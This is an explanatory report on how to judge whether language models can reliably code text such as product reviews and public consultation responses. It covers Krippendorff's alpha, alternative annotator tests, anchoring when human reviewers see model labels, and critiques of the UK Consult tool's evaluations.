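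However, the limits of 0.800 and 0.667 do not come from the formula, and critics regard them as conventions. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues use 0.80 as a rule of thumb but say that scholars still debate what is sufficient. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, which gives the same two limits from the 2019 edition of the textbook, advises stricter ones if a mistake could endanger someone's life. A fixed limit also does not account for the direction of errors. Coders with a modest alpha can report an accurate share if their mistakes cancel out, while coders with a higher alpha will report an inaccurate one if their mistakes all lean the same way.

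The minimum acceptable alpha should therefore depend on what the summary will report. Labels with an alpha of 0.70 may be good enough to decide that battery failures deserve a mention, but not to tell readers that exactly 5% of customers reported one.

### Confidence intervals and positive cases

An alpha calculated from a sample of reviews is an estimate. Researchers usually find its margin of error by bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws new samples from the existing labels, allowing repeats, and recalculates alpha each time. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. For the 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 samples and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around their estimate of 0.76. The true alpha had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 but a 95% chance of being below 0.80.

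The interval is much wider for rare claims. For the 200 headphone reviews, a standard approximation gives about 0.84 to 0.96 for the sound claim and about 0.26 to 0.78 for the battery claim. If the coders had agreed that one of the ten disputed reviews was a complaint, alpha for the battery claim would have risen from 0.52 to 0.59.

The number of reviews that express the claim (the positive cases) matters more than the total number of reviews. ATLAS.ti gives sample sizes from a formula that Krippendorff recommends. To show at the 5% significance level that alpha is at least 0.800, two coders need 139 codings if four codes are equally common. For a code that applies to only 5% of texts, the formula requires about 560 codings, of which about 28 would be positive.

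Kravets-Meinke and colleagues report recommendations to test a language model on between 100 and 1,250 randomly chosen texts. One proposal they cite is to use at least 100 texts, including at least two from the rarer class. Two complaints are far too few to measure sensitivity, the share of complaints a model finds, because the only possible results are 0%, 50% and 100%. With 50 complaints, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Finding 50 battery complaints in a random sample would mean reading about 1,000 headphone reviews.

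Picking out reviews that mention batteries takes less work, but the claim would be more common in that sample than in the full set, and alpha would probably be too high. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues suggest using a selected sample like this to train coders and refine prompts, and a random sample for the final test.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong answer

Even a high alpha from a large sample does not show that the labels are correct. Suppose the headphone coder from earlier is a language model that gives the same answer every time. Running it twice on the 10,000 reviews gives an alpha of exactly 1. But both runs contain the same 475 false complaints and miss the same 50 real ones, because any error in how the model applies the codebook is repeated on every run.

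In his guide for ATLAS.ti users, Krippendorff distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy. Stability means that a coder gives the same texts the same labels a second time, which is all that two runs of one model can show. Replicability means that different coders working independently from the same instructions give the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. He considers accuracy the strongest evidence, but trusted standards are rarely available, so content analysts mostly test replicability.

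That test requires independent coders. Krippendorff warns that agreement becomes deceptively high when coders are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result, or settle their doubts by discussion. Two language models trained on much the same text may not be independent either. If both misread "I'm on my second pair since March" as a report of battery failure, their shared error counts as agreement.

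Agreement alone doesn't establish validity, so someone also has to read a sample of the reviews marked "yes" to check that they make the claim, and a sample marked "no" to look for complaints that the coder missed. Even labels that follow the codebook perfectly can lack validity if the codebook is designed to measure the wrong thing, for example because it defines battery failure so narrowly that it leaves out most of the failures customers care about.

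### Comparing a model with people

Researchers who test a model usually calculate its agreement with human coders, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the humans agree with each other. An alpha of 0.60 between model and human would be disappointing if two humans reached 0.85 on the same reviews, but if they also reached only 0.60, the model would be doing about as well as another person. In the Cold War task that Nakamura and colleagues studied, both the humans and several models fell short of Krippendorff's limits, even with the revised codebook.

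Agreement between a model and humans also has to be measured in the same way as the human agreement it is compared with. A majority vote of several people is usually more consistent than any one of them, so a model can agree better with the majority than individual humans agree with one another, without being a better coder. When human agreement is very low, matching it does not make a model's labels usable, because labels with so little agreement would not support a reliable count, whether humans or a model produced them.

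### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human coder, or annotator. It needs at least three people to label the same random sample, with 50 to 100 texts usually enough. The steps are as follows:

1. Set aside one coder, say Ana, and keep the labels of the others.
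2. For each review, calculate the proportion of the other coders who gave the same label as the model, and the proportion who gave the same label as Ana.
3. Count the reviews on which the model scored at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana scored at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's result, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the coders are experts, 0.15 if they are trained but not expert, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
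5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's result is significantly higher than Ana's reduced result.
6. Repeat the process for every coder, with a correction for running several tests.
7. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

Suppose Ana and two other trained coders label 100 headphone reviews. The model matches the other two coders better than Ana does on 5 reviews, worse on 7, and equally well on 88. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well as Ana on 93% of reviews, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 95%. Subtracting the allowance of 0.15 lowers Ana's figure to 80%, so the model wins this comparison easily. A model that passes may therefore be slightly worse than a person but much cheaper.

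Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. They warn that researchers could help a model pass by comparing it with careless coders, so anyone using the test should also publish the agreement among the human coders.

Rare claims are a more serious problem for review summaries. Suppose three coders agree perfectly that 5 of 100 headphone reviews report a battery failure, and a program marks all 100 "no". It ties with each person on 95 reviews and loses on 5. With any of the three suggested allowances, it passes the test without finding any of the complaints. Something similar happened in the study when people rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5. They gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model to pass also gave it very often. Calderon and colleagues propose a correction that gives more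 weight to rare labels, and anyone testing a model on uncommon complaints should use it.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that uses alpha directly. For each text, it takes three people's labels and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the test shows that this raises disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by less than 10%. The same people don't have to label every text, which makes the test easier to use with large groups of coders. The program that marks everything "no" would fail this test, because replacing one of the three coders with it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

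Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Results depended heavily on the task, and every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews. One image dataset had correct answers from a separate source, so they could check the test against those answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human coders passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

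They recommend using the test only when alpha among the humans is at least 0.2, because a model that labels at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. The 0.2 minimum is far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. A model can therefore pass on a task where neither its labels nor the humans' labels are reliable enough to support a reported share.

A model can also pass with a group of coders as a whole but agree poorly with some of its members, which matters for public consultations. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues treated all the coders as one group. Only one of the four passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and the other three failed among Latinx coders.

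Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human coders. If all three coders wrongly coded "I'm on my second pair since March" as a battery failure, a model that made the same mistake would agree with them perfectly, while one that followed the codebook would score lower.

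## Human reference labels and the effect of showing coders the machine's answer

To test a model against people, researchers have to choose whose labels to treat as correct. One person's labels contain that person's mistakes. Suppose someone codes all 10,000 headphone reviews by hand and makes the same 525 errors as the headphone coder. A model that made no errors would have an F1 score of 0.63 against those labels. Swapping the two sets of labels swaps precision and sensitivity, so F1 is the same whichever set counts as correct. Researchers therefore can't tell from F1 who made the mistakes.

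### Single-coder, adjudicated and blind labels

Single-coder labels, which come from one person per text, are the cheapest kind, but without a second coder nobody can tell the model's errors from the person's.

To produce adjudicated labels, two or more people code each text separately, then another person settles their disagreements by going back to the codebook. This catches slips, such as overlooking "Dead by August" at the end of a long review. It can't settle an ambiguous review, so the adjudicator should be free to answer "unclear". A majority vote of three coders is a common substitute, but two coders who forget the rule about older versions will outvote the one who remembers it.

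Labels are blind if the coders did not see the model's answer before they decided. Both single-coder and adjudicated labels can be blind. Many projects instead show people the model's labels, ask them to correct any mistakes, and score the model against the corrected version. This is convenient because the same work improves the labels and produces a score, but the model's labels can influence the answers it is tested against.

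### Three tests of Consult

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools, has developed Consult to help analyse the responses. Language models draft a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a model then assigns themes to every response. A theme, such as "freedom of choice" in a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, serves the same purpose as a claim but is usually broader.

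*Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes an early test of the Consult tool, completed in November 2024. Two policy advisers each identified the themes in 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the answers that counted as correct. Consult agreed with the senior adviser 62% of the time. This makes it look as good as a person when compared with how often the two advisers agreed with each other, also 62%, but worse when compared with how often they agreed with the senior adviser, 70% to 73%. The senior adviser's answers were one person's judgement, and colleagues who had worked on the same consultation may have shared some habits of interpretation.

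In later evaluations, reviewers instead saw each response beside the themes that Consult had assigned to it, and ticked or unticked boxes where they disagreed. The evaluators calculated an F1 score for each response. If Consult assigned themes A and B and the reviewer settled on A, B and C, precision is 1, sensitivity is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The published score is the average over all responses except those with no themes. This average gives little weight to rare themes. If Consult missed every instance of a theme that applies to 5% of responses, the scores of the other 95% would not change.

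| | Scotland | Water Commission | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Consult against reviewers | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.816 |
| F1, reviewers against each other | Not measured | 0.74 | 0.710 |
| Responses whose themes reviewers left unchanged | 60% | 64% to 69% | 73% |
| Responses given identical themes by both reviewers | Not measured | 55% | 65% |

The Scottish test used a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 responses. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that six officials divided the responses between them, so each response had only one reviewer. For a human baseline, they cite an earlier test on another consultation, in which two reviewers agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.81.

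The Scottish reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. Much of the disagreement was over a few themes. On Question 2, 84 of the 148 removals were of theme A, and 70 of the 216 additions were of theme B. In Consult's original labels, A was the most common theme, with 318 responses, and B was second, with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A had 250.

Consult applied the label "Other", meant for responses that fitted none of the themes, 47 times, whereas the reviewers applied it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had labelled some people who gave an unlisted reason as giving none. Some of the 793 responses contained no new theme, because reviewers also used "Other" for negative comments, and sometimes by mistake when they had overlooked an existing theme. The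 reviewers later said that Consult's first, longer list had covered most of the themes they found missing.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses to its call for evidence. Two groups of reviewers checked the labels that the AI tool Consult gave to responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* states that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the reviewers because Consult had two groups it could match and each group had only one. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's list of its publications, gives fairer figures, reporting that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

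If 64% and 69% are the results for the two groups on the same responses, both groups kept Consult's themes about 50% of the time (64 + 69 − 83), which accounts for nearly all of the 55% on which they agreed. Both groups changed the themes in 17% of cases (100 − 83), and they agreed on less than a third of those. Perhaps Consult was right about the easy responses and the rest were hard for everyone. But the groups may also have agreed because they started from the same suggestion.

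The largest test used the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits and employment support and involved 125 reviewers. In the first phase, two people independently checked Consult's themes for 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions. Policy experts then gave further feedback on the themes. In the second phase, a single reviewer checked each of another 70,738 responses. Together, the reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498 in this phase. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes that Consult's labelling is at least as good as a human process, because Consult's F1 score in the second phase (0.816) was higher than the F1 score between reviewers in the first (0.710).

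The Incubator for AI suggests that reviewers added more themes than they removed because they were more inclined than Consult to include a theme. Another explanation is that Consult misses themes, which would make its counts too low. Reviewers may also have overlooked some of these omissions, since a missing theme is harder to notice than a wrong one on the screen.

### Experiments on anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly it affects people who code text. They used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccines, and a codebook with 20 labels. Five crowd workers coded each excerpt without help. Other groups of five saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text or as highlighted options. A label counted as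 correct if at least three of the five people chose it. The experiment used 410 people in total, including those in further trials with a second model and with conversations from Boston.

GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had no help, and the same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.79 against those of people who had read its suggestions as text. The largest increase, from 0.20 to 0.76, was for a label about health education and support from community organisations. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The groups chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared.

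The suggestions also changed what the coded conversations appeared to show. Unaided coders found 4 excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data. Coders who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which moved this motive from last to joint second among the codebook's three personal motives.

These results show that a model's score is unreliable when it is measured against labels from people who saw the model's suggestions, because those labels are not an independent test. They do not prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. Suggestions may remind crowd workers of labels they would otherwise overlook, and the experiment had no expert answers to compare the labels with. Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence and that the task was deliberately ambiguous.

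*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, found that seeing the machine's suggestions also influences experts. Four policy experts assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of four interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert coded one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, so each interview was coded once each way. Agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them. On all four interviews, the expert who saw the suggestions agreed with GPT-4 more than the one who did not. With only four experts and four interviews, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the larger experiment.

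### Is Consult as good as people?

Showing reviewers the model's labels can produce the pattern in the Consult results, even when the model is poor. Suppose two people check the headphone coder's 10,000 labels, which contain 525 errors (475 false complaints and 50 missed ones). Each reviewer corrects a random 20% of the errors, removing 95 false complaints and finding 10 missed ones, and changes nothing else.

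| Comparison | Labels that differ | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and correct labels | 525 | 0.63 |
| Model and a reviewer who saw its labels | 105 | 0.94 |
| The two reviewers | 168 | 0.90 |
| A reviewer and correct labels | 420 | 0.69 |

The model appears to agree with the reviewers better than they agree with each other, although more than half of the complaints it reported were false. Each reviewer differs from the model only where that reviewer made a correction, but the two reviewers differ wherever exactly one of them did. If there are E errors and each reviewer corrects a proportion p of them, the expected numbers of differences are:

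model and reviewer: p × E

two reviewers: 2p(1 − p) × E

The second number is larger whenever p is below one half. Careless reviewers also make the model look better, because its F1 against them approaches 1 as they correct fewer errors. Both reviewers will tend to catch the obvious errors, which makes their labels more similar, so the real effect may be weaker than in this example.

In a blind test, the same pattern would be good evidence for the model. People have different habits, so a model that usually gives the most common interpretation can match each person better than they match one another. The Consult evaluations don't show whether the pattern came from this effect or from anchoring.

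The Work and Pensions comparison is also flawed because its two scores come from different phases. The reviewers scored 0.710 before the last round of feedback on the themes, and Consult scored 0.816 after it. If the feedback made the themes clearer, two reviewers might also have agreed more closely after it. This can't be checked, because each response in the second phase had only one reviewer.

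The same evaluation covered a separate set of responses from a campaign website, where scores changed greatly between phases. In the first phase, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 with one reviewer and 0.42 with the other, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, its F1 with a single reviewer was about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls this a marked improvement and concludes that Consult matches, and may surpass, the usual agreement between people.

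The rise has several other possible explanations. Changes to the themes may have removed the ones that caused most of the disagreement. The second sample was half the size, at 500 responses per question, and may have been easier. The reviewers may have been different, or the same reviewers may have learned to interpret the themes as Consult did or become less inclined to challenge it. Seeing Consult's themes cannot by itself explain the rise, because reviewers saw them in both phases. The low scores in the first phase also count against strong anchoring, since they show that reviewers were willing to make many changes. But the second phase had no second reviewer, so there is no human score to compare with 0.86.

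The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both blind and non-blind tests of another government tool, which the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool had an F1 of 0.75 on 11 questions when compared with labels that people had produced without seeing its output. It had an F1 of 0.93 on seven questions when compared with labels that officials had produced by amending the tool's own. Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different questions. The officials also knew the policy area well, whereas crowd workers had helped to produce some of the blind labels.

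The Department for Transport had more than one person code the same responses for some of its questions. The tool's agreement with these coders was generally similar to or higher than their agreement with one another. If they coded without seeing the tool's labels, this is stronger evidence than the Consult results that such tools can match human coders. Consult's published evaluations do not establish that it matches human coders, though it may well do so.

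### Do exact counts matter?

The Incubator for AI argues that policy decisions depend more on which themes are most common than on exact counts. It would worry if errors moved the top theme to third place, but not if Consult counted that theme 280 times instead of 300. In the Work and Pensions test, the reviewers' changes moved themes by half a place in the ranking on average, and only four of the 140 themes moved more than two places. That calculation left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, because a small change in a rare theme's count can move it several places.

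It is reasonable to treat the counts in a consultation as approximate, because people choose whether to respond, so 30% of responses does not mean 30% of the public. A good argument can also matter even if only one person makes it. For these reasons, the Department for Transport's guidance encourages phrases such as "a dominant view was" instead of exact percentages.

However, rankings can also be wrong. In Scotland, the top two themes of Question 2 changed places, and on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. The crowd-worker experiment suggests that anchoring can also change a ranking. If reviewers leave some of a model's errors uncorrected, the ranking after their review will be too close to the model's, and comparing the two will understate the errors in the model's ranking.

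The argument also holds only if the published summary avoids exact figures. The Independent Water Commission (2025) cited the evaluation of Consult as assurance that the tool was effective, then reported themes as percentages. Among the 361 responses to one question, climate resilience appeared in 11%, holistic water management in 10%, and regulation and accountability in 9%. About four responses separate each theme from the next, so a few coding errors could change their order.

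Product reviews depend on exact counts even more. A shopper deciding whether to buy the headphones needs to know the rate of battery failure as well as its rank among complaints, which might be third whether the summary gives the headphone coder's 9.25% or the true 5%.

### A sounder test and its cost

A better way to find out how accurate a model is would be to have people code a random sample blind and then adjudicate their disagreements. For the headphone reviews, the steps would be as follows:

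1. Finish the codebook and the prompt before the test begins. If either changes later, draw a new sample.
2. Draw the sample at random from all 10,000 reviews, including those that the model marked "no".
3. Have two trained people code every review in the sample, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.
4. Calculate alpha between the two coders before anyone settles their disagreements.
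5. Have a third person adjudicate the disagreements, also without seeing the model's labels.
6. Compare the model's labels with the adjudicated ones.

Comparing the model's accuracy with the two coders' accuracy against the adjudicated labels favours the coders, because whenever they agree, their shared answer becomes the reference label, even if it is wrong. A fair human benchmark needs another person who codes the sample blind and plays no part in producing the reference labels. The alternative annotator test avoids the problem in a similar way, by comparing the model and each person only with the other coders.

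Errors that both coders make are harder to correct, since the adjudicator never sees them. The adjudicator can re-examine the reviews on which the model disagreed with both coders, but this alone would bias the reference labels, because it can only change them in the model's favour. The adjudicator should also re-examine a random selection of the reviews on which all three agreed, without knowing which group each review came from.

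At 30 seconds a review, two people would need about 17 hours in total to code the 1,000 or so reviews that yield 50 battery complaints. If they disagreed on 50 reviews, adjudicating them at two minutes each would add less than two hours. A separate human benchmark would take about eight hours more. Checking the model's labels on all 10,000 reviews would take about 56 hours and still not produce an independent score. This assumes 20 seconds a review, close to the median times of 19 and 23 seconds in two of the Consult tests.

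Rarer claims require much more labelling, since finding 50 examples of a complaint that appears in 1% of reviews would require a sample of 5,000. A consultation with 17 questions also has 17 lists of themes to test. But in the Work and Pensions test, two people already judged 1,000 responses to each question. Hiding Consult's themes from them would have made that phase blind without adding any judgements, though each judgement might have taken longer.

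It is uncertain how much time suggestions save coders. The experts in the study by Choi and colleagues worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. The crowd workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

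A team that has to show reviewers the model's labels can still estimate how much the reviewers anchor on them. It could hide the labels for a random part of the sample and compare the results. It could also plant errors. If it added 100 false battery complaints to the reviewers' queue and they removed 60, that would suggest they catch about 60% of such errors, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as the model's own.

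### What reviewing a model's labels is still good for

Correcting a model's labels can improve them even when the corrected labels are a poor test of the model. In the headphone example, each reviewer fixed only a fifth of the errors, but this raised the F1 against the correct labels from 0.63 to 0.69. A more careful reviewer could remove most of the 475 wrong complaint labels by checking the 925 reviews that the model marked as complaints, which would take about five hours at 20 seconds each. This would not find the 50 complaints that the model missed.

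Review also shows which parts of the codebook need work. The Scottish reviewers removed theme A from more than a quarter of the responses Consult had assigned it to, which suggests that its definition was unclear or that Consult applied it too broadly. They also often chose "Other", which showed that the list of themes was incomplete. In the Work and Pensions test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses, so that test's list of themes probably had no large gaps.

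The Department for Transport concludes that people's time is best spent checking the list of themes and interpreting the results, and makes a formal check of the individual labels optional. Checking the list is important because the model cannot assign a theme that is missing from it, but anchoring can affect this work too. In another part of the study by Choi and colleagues, two experts who saw GPT-4's list of topics agreed on 12 of their own, most of them close to the model's, while two who worked without it agreed on 27. All four experts drew up a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Reviewers may therefore find more gaps if they read a sample of responses and note the themes before they look at the model's list.

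Full human review is likely to become less common. The Scottish officials said they would prefer not to check every response. The UK government has announced that it will use Consult on major consultations without checking every response, although officials will still review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. *Consult* (2026) describes a waiting list for the tool and plans to make it available across government in 2027. If most labels go unchecked, the most direct way to find out how many are wrong would be to have people label a random sample of responses from each consultation without seeing the machine's labels.

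## How reliable language models are as coders

In tests published in 2026, the best language models matched people's labels about as well as people matched one another's when the texts stated outright what the coder was looking for. The models did much worse when they had to infer it. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the scores below include dates.

### High scores on synthetic texts

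The highest scores come from ContentBench, a public set of coding tests. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports September 2025 results for 59 low-cost models on 1,000 short posts about academic papers. The codebook had five categories: genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral questions and statements about procedure. The ten best models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of the posts, and could code 50,000 posts for about $1 to $5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, scored 80% on the half of the posts that was split evenly among the categories.

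These results don't show how models compare with people, because the test had no human coders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post stayed in the test only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. Haman then checked the labels. This removed posts that strong models found ambiguous. Several of the top scorers also come from the same families as the three labelling models, so similarities between them may have raised their scores. Each post made a single point in about 80 words. A real headphone review may make six points, contain typing errors or fail to say what stopped working, and ContentBench doesn't test any of this.

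*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) also used synthetic texts, but compared the models with people. The texts were 150 answers to a question about what refugees in a camp still needed. Coders chose the main need from nine categories, such as food, physical safety and "other". Two experienced people coded the answers with an agreement (alpha) of 0.94, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. In April 2026, 32 of 46 combinations of model and settings reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the resulting labels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.92, while Mistral Large 3 reached 0.17.

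Settings mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Turning on the built-in reasoning mode raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.65 to 0.84. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and was also one of the models tested, which may have favoured it. The study comes from KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that offers AI-assisted coding.

### Real texts and two conditions for reliability

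Scores are usually lower on texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and this is true of human coders too. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, took about 1,200 messages and conversations from three published experiments in which people played games for money. Three research assistants and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat) coded them on 16 yes-or-no categories, such as whether a player made a promise. Baranski and colleagues call a model's coding reliable if it meets two conditions:

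1. It differs from human coding no more than two separate human codings differ from each other.
2. It leads to the same conclusions about how the messages affected what the players did.

The models' combined labels met both criteria. Their average kappa with the research assistants was 0.75, while the assistants' kappa with the original studies' coders was 0.68. That comparison slightly favours the models, because the original coders had worked from different instructions. Between single coders with the same instructions, kappa was 0.68 for a model and a person and 0.67 for two people. The models' labels also reproduced the direction of all 12 effects that the assistants' labels showed, and the statistical significance of 10 of them.

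The second condition is necessary because a model can agree well with people and still be less accurate than they are. Suppose a person labels 90% of messages correctly, and a model that tries to imitate this person gives the same label 82% of the time. A second person who is also right 90% of the time, and makes independent mistakes, would agree with the first equally often:

second person and first person: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

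model and correct labels: 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756

The model therefore meets the first condition, but it is right only 76% of the time. When Baranski and colleagues simulated experiments with these figures, the second condition failed in 36% of the runs that met the first. For a review summary, the equivalent second condition is that the model's labels and people's labels lead to the same statement about the battery.

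Four other studies compared models with people on real texts:

- *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) sorted software engineering papers by which of 22 problems they addressed.
- *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) used 903 answers from a survey of European PhD students. The coders had no fixed list of codes and had to develop their own.
- van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues, in *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, applied ten codes to 31 articles.
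- *Agreement Is Not Quality* used 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI assistant, and a codebook with 72 codes.

| Study | Models | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baranski and colleagues | Three older models combined (published June 2026) | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.75 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | One model (published November 2026) | Kappa 0.62 | Kappa 0.64 to 0.80 |
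| *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* | GPT-5.4 (published August 2026) | Rand index 0.68 | Rand index 0.61 |
| van den Berkmortel and colleagues | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (run October to November 2025) | Alpha 0.70 | Alpha 0.49 and 0.51 |
| *Agreement Is Not Quality* | Five, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (published July 2026) | Jaccard 0.52 | Jaccard 0.23 to 0.34 |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different measures. The adjusted Rand index measures how similarly two coders group the same answers, corrected for chance agreement. Jaccard similarity is the number of codes that both coders gave a message, divided by the number that at least one of them gave it.

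An independent expert in education preferred the models' codes almost as often as people's, so the low scores in the last row do not show that the models coded badly. The expert compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons of a person with a model where the expert had a clear preference, the expert chose the person's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. Only one expert judged these pairs, and another might have preferred the people's codes more often.

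### The closest test to product reviews

In *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026) gave GPT-4 the text of 28,900 product reviews and asked it to work out how many stars each reviewer had awarded. It was right for 63% of the reviews, one star out for about 32%, and two or more stars out for about 5%. Its ratings correlated with the reviewers' at 0.76. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might do better.

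A star rating is a convenient reference label because the customer supplied it, but it is an imperfect measure of what the text says. It is an overall verdict, which may depend on things the customer never wrote down. Customers also use the scale differently, so the same words can accompany three stars from one person and four from another. And a rating doesn't identify the particular claims in a review. One customer praised the "gorgeous sound" of headphones whose battery died after ten months, and gave them four stars. A model that guessed three would be wrong about the rating, but could still have found the battery complaint. The 37% error rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a model misreads a claim.

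An experiment with 1,063 people suggests that some of these errors occur because the reviews are poor guides to their authors' ratings, even for human readers. Each person read one of 400 reviews, without its rating, and guessed how many stars the author had given. For each extra star of error by GPT-4 on a review, people's average error was about 0.4 stars larger, after adjusting for the review's rating and length and the reader's age. The experiment doesn't show whether people or GPT-4 guessed better.

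GPT-4's errors were largest for one-star reviews. This matters for an agent that looks for complaints, although the agent could get the star rating wrong and still find the complaint.

### Random and systematic errors

Coding each review several times and taking the most common answer can remove random errors, which vary between runs. It won't remove systematic errors, which recur in every run, and neither will coding more reviews.

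Most of the errors in the 2026 studies appear to be systematic. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, four models coded the teachers' messages twice, and kappa between the two runs was 0.87 or higher for each model. In the refugee test, the models with an alpha of at least 0.80 gave each text the same code in all seven runs. Baranski and colleagues ran each model five times and found that repeats added little. Adding different models helped more, but the gain was still modest, which they attribute to shared biases.

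Many of these errors come from models assigning codes too freely. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied 181 and 183 codes to the Dutch newspaper articles, whereas the human coder applied 138. The code for exhausted nurses appeared 16 times in the human coding, 27 times in Gemini's and 38 times in GPT-5's. Both models even applied it to a sentence about administrative work. Part of the difference may come from how they divided the text. Coders chose their own passages, so a person might mark three sentences as one passage where a model marked three separate ones. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues say that dividing the text differently may also have lowered the models' alpha.

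*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes a common false positive, in which a passage discusses a criterion without using it to judge anything. A headphone review that says "battery life is what matters most in wireless headphones" could cause the same error, because it mentions the battery but makes no complaint.

Some models, however, apply too few codes. GPT-4o gave no code to 41% of the teachers' messages, compared with 2% for the human coders. Consult's reviewers also added more themes than they removed. Evaluators therefore need to measure whether a model applies too many codes or too few for each model and claim.

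### Which claims models misread

Results for individual codes are more useful than an average, because the same model can do well on one code and badly on another. In *LLM-Based Content Analysis of Sampling Methodology in Library and Information Science Research* (March 2026), Min and Kim tested four models on Korean research papers. Some questions had answers stated in the text, such as whether a study used a survey or interviews, while others required an evaluation, such as which bias most affected the sample. The table compares easy and hard codes from this study and three others.

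| Study | Easier code | Harder code |
|---|---|---|
| Min and Kim | Survey, interviews or both: kappa 0.68 to 0.89 | Main bias in the sample: kappa −0.05 to 0.07 |
| *Agreement Is Not Quality* | Grading: Jaccard 0.63 | Teachers' own training needs: Jaccard 0.03 |
| Baranski and colleagues | Promises: kappa 0.87 | Deals that leave one player out: kappa 0.46 |
| Haman | Genuine critique: 96% found | Sarcastic critique: 52% found |

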